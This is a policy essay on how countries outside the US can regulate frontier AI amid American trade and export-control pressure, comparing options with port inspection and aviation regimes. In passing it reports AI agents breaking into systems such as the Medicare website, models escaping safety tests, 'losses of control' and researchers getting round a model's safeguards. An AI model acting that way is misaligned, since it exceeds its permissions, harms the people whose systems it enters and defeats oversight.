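In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations harmed American companies. India abolished its 6% tax on online advertising from April, during trade talks with Washington. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax. Canada withdrew the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due, although its parliamentary budget office had expected it to raise C$7.2 billion over five years.

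Washington has also put pressure on regulators, with less obvious results.

| Date | American action | Rule or conduct at issue | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Opened a trade investigation into Brazil | Among other things, court orders against social networks | Brazil passed a law on children's online safety in September |
| November 2025 | Obtained a promise in a trade deal with South Korea | Rules for online platforms | South Korea agreed not to discriminate against American companies |
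| 16 December 2025 | Threatened fees or restrictions on European firms, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral | EU digital rules, soon after a €120 million fine on X | The EU kept its digital laws |
| 23 December 2025 | Barred five Europeans from entering the country | Alleged pressure on American platforms to censor speech | European governments protested |

One of the five people given visa bans was Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who oversaw the Digital Services Act. The others led organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. A visa ban is much less serious for an official than arrest would be for an executive, but it could especially hamper AI regulators, because the engineers they need to meet mostly work in California.

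The rules that governments clearly abandoned did not include any safety rules for frontier AI. The closest case is in the EU, which postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as hiring software. Some of these rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. American officials and companies wanted looser rules, but so did many European businesses, so it's hard to say how much American pressure contributed. The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2026.

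A small country has good reason to take a tariff threat seriously even if the tariff seems unlikely. Suppose the country sells $20 billion of goods a year to the United States, and a new 10% tariff would cost its exporters $1 billion. If it hopes to collect a $20 million fine from a developer, a 2% chance of the tariff creates an expected loss as large as the fine. The rule's safety benefits may still justify the risk, but a finance minister will find them harder to measure.

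Trump can no longer carry out every such threat immediately. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind many of his tariffs didn't authorise them. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 still allows tariffs against foreign practices that unfairly burden American commerce, but it requires an investigation first, which gives the other country some months to negotiate.

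#### Shielding companies from foreign orders

American courts already refuse to collect foreign fines, so a law forbidding it would change little. The SPEECH Act of 2010 goes further by stopping American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that don't meet American standards of free speech, even when the money would go to a private person. A similar law for AI could prevent an Australian hospital from collecting damages from OpenAI in California.

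Preston Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, has promoted a model law called the GRANITE Act, which would let Americans sue foreign governments that try to censor them. Wyoming legislators introduced a version. Federal law controls foreign governments' immunity from lawsuits, so a state probably can't remove it, and Congress would need to pass the law for it to have much effect on a regulator like Ofcom.

A law that forbade companies to comply would be worse for foreign regulators. A 2025 Senate bill, the PROTECT USA Act, would bar certain American companies from complying with foreign rules on environmental and human rights checks. If Congress passed an equivalent for AI, a developer could break American law by letting the AI Office evaluate its model.

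But European experience suggests that such laws often fail. An EU statute forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions, and in 2018 the EU extended it to cover sanctions on Iran. Many large European companies left Iran anyway, because the American market was worth much more to them. A frontier developer might similarly find ways to satisfy the EU, but it would probably use the American law as a reason to refuse a smaller country.

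#### After the midterms

According to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November 2026 that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Earlier that month he had said he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Foreign regulators can't infer much from these remarks about which duties he would tolerate. Requiring a foreign government's approval for each release would plainly be robust regulation, unlike requiring developers to publish a safety framework.

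By then Democrats had won both houses of Congress, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. According to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* report, the EU hopes this will make a global agreement on AI easier. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees Congress as a possible partner for talks but expects them to be slow.

From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs will be able to call developers to hearings and demand documents, and foreign regulators may learn a good deal from what the committees publish. Congress will find it much harder to stop Trump from retaliating against foreign rules, because he controls visas and trade investigations and can veto new laws. Democrats may not always want to stop him, since members of both parties have objected to foreign taxes on American technology companies.

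### Cutting foreigners off

The American government can also restrict foreigners' access to the models. Anthropic first offered its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 to a selected group, to let them repair software before attackers had similar abilities. Anton Leicht writes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that the first list included no firm or government outside the United States, and that Washington resisted when Anthropic wanted to expand it. By late May, a few American firms had a two-month head start. OpenAI likewise limited a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted users.

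At the beginning of June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let government agencies test their models for 30 days before release. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes this as voluntary, and the order says it does not create a mandatory licence. But ten days later, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone while keeping its other models available.

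Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the sequence of their return:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released generally, with strong safeguards | Released to selected partners, with fewer safeguards |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | The government approves access for some American organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts export controls | The government lifts export controls; Anthropic is still arranging wider access for partners, including foreign ones |
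| 1 July | Back worldwide | Anthropic announces that access is restored |

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same software flaws. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. Another possible reason for the order, according to press reports, was that Anthropic had let a South Korean telecoms company with links to China use Mythos without the administration's approval (Nayyar (2026), in *‘It is a Riddle, Wrapped in a Mystery, inside an Enigma’*).

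The American government didn't consult its allies about its restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that President Macron of France called the controls "strictly nationalist" and some European lawmakers called the power to impose them a "kill switch". The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that even after lifting the restrictions, his department could reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity to the government. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

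Those commitments resemble several of the duties Australia plans to impose. The United States obtained them in 18 days, without a new law, because it could stop Anthropic from serving most of the world. However, it obtained them only for itself. If Anthropic discovers that criminals are using Fable against Australian hospitals, it has promised to tell the US government, but Australia would depend on one of the two choosing to pass the warning on.

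Foreign customers may also have to compete with Beijing for access to Chinese models. Nayyar cites reports from July that the Chinese government had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. Either government could therefore cut off a country that replaced an American model with a Chinese one, although the country could keep running any open weights it had already downloaded.

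### Should dependent countries regulate at all?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that middle powers should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop models. He praises the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice as an effective tool, but expects any rule that seriously bothers a developer to fail because the company will ask Washington for help. He thinks foreign rules worked best when few politicians were paying attention, as with data protection, and that this period is over. He is unsure that the EU's transparency rules add much to California's.

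Leicht also objects that this kind of regulation now does harm, because it lets American opponents dismiss safety rules as European imports and uses a middle power's limited influence on a global problem instead of its own interests. He would rather have safety advocates help these countries defend themselves against misuse and adapt their economies. In *Regulating AI Development*, Steven Koonin (2026) similarly distinguishes regulating uses of AI, which he considers broadly feasible, from regulating frontier development, where he sees much tighter limits.

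Canada's tax supports Leicht's point about retaliation. The European Commission, however, has kept questioning OpenAI and Anthropic despite American pressure. Answering questions puts little burden on the companies, so his prediction about burdensome rules remains untested. A large fine or an order to withdraw a model would test it.

I think Leicht underrates what the EU's rules can add to California's, because each regulator has learned something the other could use. The reporting duty in California's SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI notified the EU of it under the AI Act. California, in turn, published the figure of 80 losses of control.

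His claim that foreign regulation hurts the cause of AI safety in America looks weaker after this year. Trump introduced testing before release, California sued OpenAI, and officials from both parties demanded answers. The EU's example may have slowed American politicians, but the break-ins seem to have influenced them much more.

#### Trading for access

In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, Hannah Merchant (2026) argues that because Australia needs the best models, it should secure the same access to them as Americans have, through agreements with the US government, the developers and the cloud companies that build data centres. In return, Australia would offer three things.

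- **Minerals.** China dominates the processing of many minerals used in AI hardware. Merchant finds that Australia's projected share of the supply outside China is large enough to bargain with only for neodymium and praseodymium, which go into magnets. Gallium could join them if Australia expanded its programme to a second refinery.
- **Sites for training.** American developers need electricity quickly, and Australia has land, sunshine and a close security relationship with the United States.
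- **Testing skills.** Australia's AI Safety Institute has about A$7.5 million a year, against A$132 million for Britain's, so Merchant would have it specialise in national security tests that draw on Australia's cyber agencies.

Merchant doesn't want Australia to threaten to withhold these things. She argues that they are valuable because the United States trusts Australia, and that a threat would destroy that trust. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, proposes a tougher version in which American allies offer data centres cheap energy in return for guaranteed access, and the data centres lose that energy if the guarantee fails. The companies would then have a reason to lobby Washington against new restrictions.

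Both proposals look weaker in light of the June order. Britain had agreements with Anthropic and other developers, and its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards, but British users lost access along with everyone else. Merchant proposes that Australia negotiate an exemption from American export controls. An exemption wouldn't have helped most Australians on 12 June, because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users. It might have helped Australian organisations two weeks later, when the American government began approving named organisations for access to Mythos.

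An agreement also works only if the other government honours it. Merchant notes that the United States had tied its technology deal with Britain to unrelated trade issues, which allowed it to suspend the deal as a punishment. She recommends that Australia's deal stand alone, but the United States could still ignore it, so a half-built data centre full of American chips would probably protect Australia better than a signed agreement.

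Bargaining for access could also make it harder to regulate. Merchant writes that to host training, Australia would need to convince Washington that it won't use its jurisdiction over the computers against American interests. That assurance might amount to a promise not to use the power over them that hosting would give Australia's regulator. Merchant's plan for the AI Safety Institute is also hard to reconcile with the government's November plan, in which the institute would assess models for a new regulator, and A$7.5 million a year won't pay for both jobs.

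#### Regulating because of the dependence

Others see dependence as a reason for stricter rules, because if hospitals and banks rely on a few foreign models, failures in those models can disrupt the country's essential services. Nayyar urges organisations outside the United States to treat reliance on a few American AI suppliers as a serious operational risk. He cites Australia's banking regulator, which warned in June that relying on overseas suppliers makes such risks harder to manage.

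This argument is persuasive for rules on local users. Australia could require its banks to keep a tested replacement for any model they can't work without, and no foreign government could prevent it. With such a rule in place, the June order would have been an inconvenience, especially as Anthropic's older models kept running.

Countries also have reasons to regulate that don't stem from dependence on American models. Services Australia didn't have to be an OpenAI customer for OpenAI's agent to enter the Medicare website. Even a country with guaranteed access to every American model, and a replacement for each, would need to hear about such a break-in in less than twelve weeks. Requiring prompt warnings is a small burden on developers and a weak justification for American tariffs, particularly when two American states already require incident reports.

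## What can countries do together that one cannot do alone?

A small country struggles to enforce even a modest duty, such as reporting a break-in promptly, against a developer that has little to lose there. A group of countries can make compliance cheaper, learn more about the developer, threaten more of its sales, or persuade its home government to act. Each of these requires a different kind of agreement, and the agreements that would achieve the most are the hardest to maintain.

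### Four kinds of agreement

| Agreement | What it improves | What a member gives up | Why a member might leave or cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical duties | The developer's cost of complying | Freedom to write its own rules | Voters want a stricter rule after a local scandal, or a developer offers investment in return for a weaker one |
| Shared tests and incident reports | What regulators know | Secrecy about its own weaknesses, and its testers' time | It would rather keep a useful discovery for its own security agencies |
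| Joint penalties or sales bans | What the developer loses by refusing | Use of a model that its own people want | The developer or its home government rewards it for staying out |
| A treaty with the home country | Power over engineers, records and unreleased models | The home country gives up some freedom to favour its own companies | The home country fears that a rival will get ahead |

If countries imposed identical duties, a developer could write one incident report and send it to Canberra, Nairobi and Brasília. Each country would still enforce its own law, but proof that the developer had broken one law would help to prove that it had broken the others. Most countries are far from having identical duties. Schwab and colleagues found that sixteen of the twenty middle powers they studied had provisions in at least three of the four areas covered. But three-quarters of the binding instruments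 did not define general-purpose AI, so two regulators might be asking about different models. Countries that copy each other's rules can also copy mistakes, such as a definition of a reportable incident too narrow to cover the Medicare breach.

Countries can divide the work of testing a model, with one AI safety institute checking whether it can attack computers and another whether it helps people make biological weapons. However, a developer might give an institute early access to a model only if the institute keeps the results confidential. Ansari says no jurisdiction can build on its own either shared certification authorities or mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's certificate. Incident reports are also more useful when countries combine them. For example, Transluce's findings about OpenAI's agents connected probes of American and Australian websites, a pattern that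 neither country could see from its own reports.

Countries could agree that when one of them finds a serious breach, all of them will suspend the developer's sales. They could also collect each other's fines, as Australia and New Zealand do for some penalties. If OpenAI had nothing to seize in Kenya, an Irish court could seize the company's shares in its Irish subsidiary on Kenya's behalf. Ireland would first have to trust Kenya's procedures, and it would want a right to refuse to collect fines that punished a company for political reasons.

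Only an agreement with the home government can get officials into the developer's offices. The OECD's 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention also relies on home governments. Each member must prosecute its own companies for bribing foreign officials, and the other members review its record. For years the United States was the most active enforcer, but in February 2025 President Trump paused new cases under the American bribery law, arguing that it put American companies at a disadvantage. Enforcement resumed that June under narrower guidelines. A president who thought American AI companies were in a race with China would have an even stronger reason to pause enforcement against them.

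The home country also needs a rule worth enforcing. The White House has an "Accord on Super Intelligence" with six frontier developers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the accord may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety standards. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets the companies define their own oversight. A treaty obliging the United States to enforce the accord would therefore give other countries very little.

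### Five small markets

In the earlier example, a country that accounts for 1% of a developer's revenue could not make the developer delay each release worldwide for a month, because ignoring the rule would cost the developer only $220 million, including $20 million in fines. Suppose five such countries require the same delay and all agree to punish any breach.

| Who requires the delay | Profit lost by leaving those markets | Cost of complying | Cost of ignoring the rule | Developer's best choice |
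|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country | $400 million | $1 billion | $220 million | Ignore the rule |
| Five countries | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1.1 billion | Comply |
| Four, after one drops out | $1.6 billion | $1 billion | $880 million | Ignore the rule |
| Four that can each collect $100 million in fines | $1.6 billion | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | Comply |

A country that provides 1% of the developer's revenue can therefore decide whether the world gets the extra month. The developer would save $120 million a year if one member left, so it could afford to offer that member a data centre or cheap subscriptions for its schools. The home government could also get a member to leave by threatening a tariff.

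A sixth member would let the group survive one departure. But each member could then leave and still benefit from the delay, while the others risked a dispute with Washington. If two members left for this reason, the group would fail. Bank guarantees seem to offer better protection. If each country required the developer to provide a bank guarantee for $100 million in fines, four countries would be enough instead of five, and the group would depend less on sales bans that hurt its own hospitals and businesses.

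The developer also has to believe the threat. If it thinks each of the five countries has only an 80% chance of acting, the expected cost of ignoring the rule falls to $880 million, the same as if one country had left the group. A written agreement that sets out what each member must do, and by when, would make the threat more credible than a joint declaration would.

### What exists so far

None of the existing international arrangements can make a frontier developer do anything.

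| Body or process | What it does | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Government institutes compare methods and run joint tests | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Commits governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Governments that ratify it must act, but it has no fines and leaves them much choice over private companies |
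| G7 Hiroshima process | Sets principles for developers of advanced AI, who can report on their practices through the OECD | Nothing |
| Technology Stability Board, proposed by Canada | Would evaluate models before release | Undecided |
| US–China dialogue | Officials discuss AI, with a channel for incidents | Nothing that either government has made public |

Ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul in 2024 to launch the network of institutes, according to Digiworld's *Global leaders agree to launch international network of AI Safety Institutes*. The network could become the group's shared laboratory, but each institute would bring only the access it had negotiated at home.

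The Hiroshima process comes closest to a single filing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that answered its common questionnaire in 2025. A country could make the same questionnaire compulsory for developers that sell there, with almost no extra burden on those that already answer it. The country would need to add questions about incidents and unreleased models.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is a formal treaty, which the United States signed in 2024 under President Biden. It focuses more on governments' duties than on dangerous capabilities, and it exempts national security. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it, none of them from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. China therefore took no part in the negotiations.

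#### Canada's board

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 22 September 2026 that he had discussed a "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts. The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that the board would evaluate models before release, and that Prime Minister Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board. Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, had earlier proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" on the same pattern.

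The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. The Board agrees on standards, names the banks whose failure would endanger the world economy, and reviews whether its members have done what they promised. Its members are the finance ministries, central banks and regulators of the main economies, including the United States and China. They enforce the standards at home, because the Board itself has no legal power over banks. In August 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 ministers about frontier AI and asked authorities to support safe model release (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

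A technology board without the United States would resemble a financial board without the countries where the big banks are based. It could still be useful if its members barred developers from selling models that the board had not evaluated. The board would then have the power of their combined markets, though its members would face the temptations in the five-country example. Canada has not said publicly whether it wants this, or what would happen to a developer that refused evaluation. Carney's latest proposals are more modest. *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, at a summit in Shenzhen in November, he suggested starting with ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. On 3 December, Solomon said that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board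 is urgent*).

The US government opposes new institutions of this kind. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) describes an American request in September that G20 members create no new bodies to govern AI. According to EconoTimes, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, had already said in February that "we totally reject global governance of AI". Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to broker a global agreement. However, the G20 can't compel its members to do anything.

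#### The United States and China

Axios reported in September 2026 that the two home governments, the United States and China, had agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for incidents (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

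The United States and China have some common ground on testing. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from a security policy centre in Geneva, notes that the US government's voluntary scheme and the Shanghai AI Lab's own framework both provide for testing before release. But an agreement between the two countries could leave other countries out. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might learn of it within hours through the incident channel, but neither government would have to warn Australia that the same agent had been there too.

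### How ports inspect foreign ships

Shipping had a similar enforcement problem. An owner can register a ship in almost any country, and that country, called the flag state, is mainly responsible for checking that the ship is safe. Some flag states did this badly, but their ships kept sailing into other countries' waters.

In 1982 fourteen European countries agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports under common rules. This agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, is between maritime authorities and isn't a treaty, though EU law later made similar rules binding on EU members. It works in several steps:

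1. Each ship gets a risk rating, based partly on its age, its operator and its flag state's record.
2. Inspectors board the riskiest ships most often, and check them against international safety and pollution treaties.
3. They record the result in a database that every member can see.
4. If a ship is dangerous, they detain it until the owner repairs it, and the owner pays for the inspection.
5. If a ship fails repeatedly, all the members can refuse it entry, for at least three months the first time.

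The members inspect ships roughly 17,000 times a year and detain the ship in about 4% of cases. They also apply the treaties to ships from countries that never ratified them, so that an owner gains nothing by registering a ship in one of those countries.

Much of this would work for AI models on sale. A group of regulators could share a database of tests and incidents, examine developers with poor records more often, and suspend a failing model in every member's market until the developer fixed it. Like the ports, they would act only on their own territory, so they wouldn't need permission from the developer's home country. They could also treat a developer the same way whether or not its government had joined.

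The comparison with port inspection fails in three ways. A port inspector can examine the whole ship, but a regulator testing a commercial model sees only what the developer has put on sale. Ships are also easier to replace. If Rotterdam detains a freighter, another can usually carry the next cargo, whereas suspending one of the few frontier developers could disrupt thousands of businesses. Finally, detaining a ship prevents it from sinking elsewhere, but a model suspended in Australia keeps running in Texas, and its agents can still enter Australian computers from there.

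Members also have a direct reason to detain an unsafe ship, because it could sink off their own coast. An escaped AI agent gives countries a similar reason to act, but a slow rise in misuse elsewhere gives them a much weaker one.

### How regulators rely on each other's aircraft checks

In aviation, the country that designs an airliner checks and certifies its design. Other countries mostly rely on that work and re-examine only the features they consider new or risky, so the manufacturer doesn't have to pass dozens of full examinations. Each country can still ground the aircraft or close its airspace to it.

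Regulators used that power against the Boeing 737 MAX. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had certified the aircraft and at first let it keep flying. China grounded it on 11 March, Australia, Singapore and the EU did so the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March. Investigators later criticised the FAA for letting Boeing's own employees do much of the safety work. The EU's regulator did its own review before letting the aircraft return in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

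A similar division of labour could suit frontier AI. American officials have the best access to American models, so other countries could use their results and repeat only the tests that worried them. That would require the United States to share those results, which it has not promised to do. A developer can also decline the tests, whereas Boeing can't sell an airliner without a certificate. Aviation regulators have detailed standards for how strong a wing must be, but there is no comparable standard for how reliably a model must stay within its test environment.

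The 737 MAX case also suggests that other countries should keep some testers of their own. Without engineers who could judge Boeing's repairs, the EU would have had to rely on the FAA's judgment again. For a small country, paying for part of a shared team would be much cheaper than hiring its own. But the review of the 737 MAX took nearly two years, and a frontier model would be obsolete by then.

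#### Who investigates an accident

Aviation's rules for investigating accidents may be easier to apply to AI than its certificates. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries where it was designed, built and registered have a right to take part. The investigation is meant to prevent another crash, not to assign blame.

Under a similar rule for AI, Australia would have led the investigation of the Medicare breach, and American officials would have helped it obtain OpenAI's logs. The United States might accept this more readily than a duty to fine its own companies. The rule would also help the United States investigate if a Chinese agent broke into an American network. It would have to define where an AI accident happens, because one agent can enter computers in four countries in an afternoon. The country with the most serious damage could lead the investigation,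 with the others as partners.

### Does it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue in a 2026 Chatham House study, summarised by Schwab and colleagues, that three things block meaningful global coordination: private companies hold the data on what models can do, great-power rivalry rules out binding commitments, and international institutions can't enforce anything. Wilkinson and colleagues expect coordination to become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where countries can build on existing institutions.

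The break-ins of 2026 crossed borders, and governments have responded. On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents and possibly a new body to verify compliance. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that they cited AI systems that had escaped safety tests and entered real systems without permission. The EU's Henna Virkkunen used the Hugging Face break-in to argue for a global pact, according to Uuk. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

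Governments had made similar promises before the break-ins. In 2024, 27 governments and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for unacceptable risk, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, but the next summit, in Paris, ended without any. A later statement from New Delhi, supported by 86 countries including the United States and China, contained no binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*. The September call is more specific, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign it.

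All three obstacles that Wilkinson and colleagues identified remain. OpenAI still holds the logs, the United States still rejects a global body, and no new institution has any power. Rivalry has eased a little, now that Washington and Beijing have a channel for incidents. So far the year fits their prediction, although a sceptic can always say that the crisis wasn't big enough, since nobody died and, as far as OpenAI knows, the Medicare breach exposed no patient's records.

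Schwab and colleagues' argument is weaker against agreements that don't need the great powers. The countries behind the September call, including those in the EU's single market, buy far more AI than the five small countries in the example. They could adopt a single form for reporting incidents, pool their testers and collect each other's fines without a treaty that the United States would have to sign. Schwab and colleagues also cite Hodes (2026), who expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually become common tests and standards that buyers demand.

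Such a group might need to offer its members more than safety to stay together. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in consultations before a UN meeting in July, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. At the Bridgetown summit in November, participants proposed regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries, according to Xinhua. If access to such a pool depended on enforcing the common rules, a member that left would lose something it wanted, and a developer would have to offer more to tempt it away.

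The history of port inspections partly supports Wilkinson and colleagues. In March 1978 the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil, and the public outcry led to the Paris agreement four years later. But several European maritime authorities had already drawn up a narrower agreement on crews' living and working conditions, which was about to take effect when the tanker ran aground. After the spill they could extend an inspection system they had already designed.
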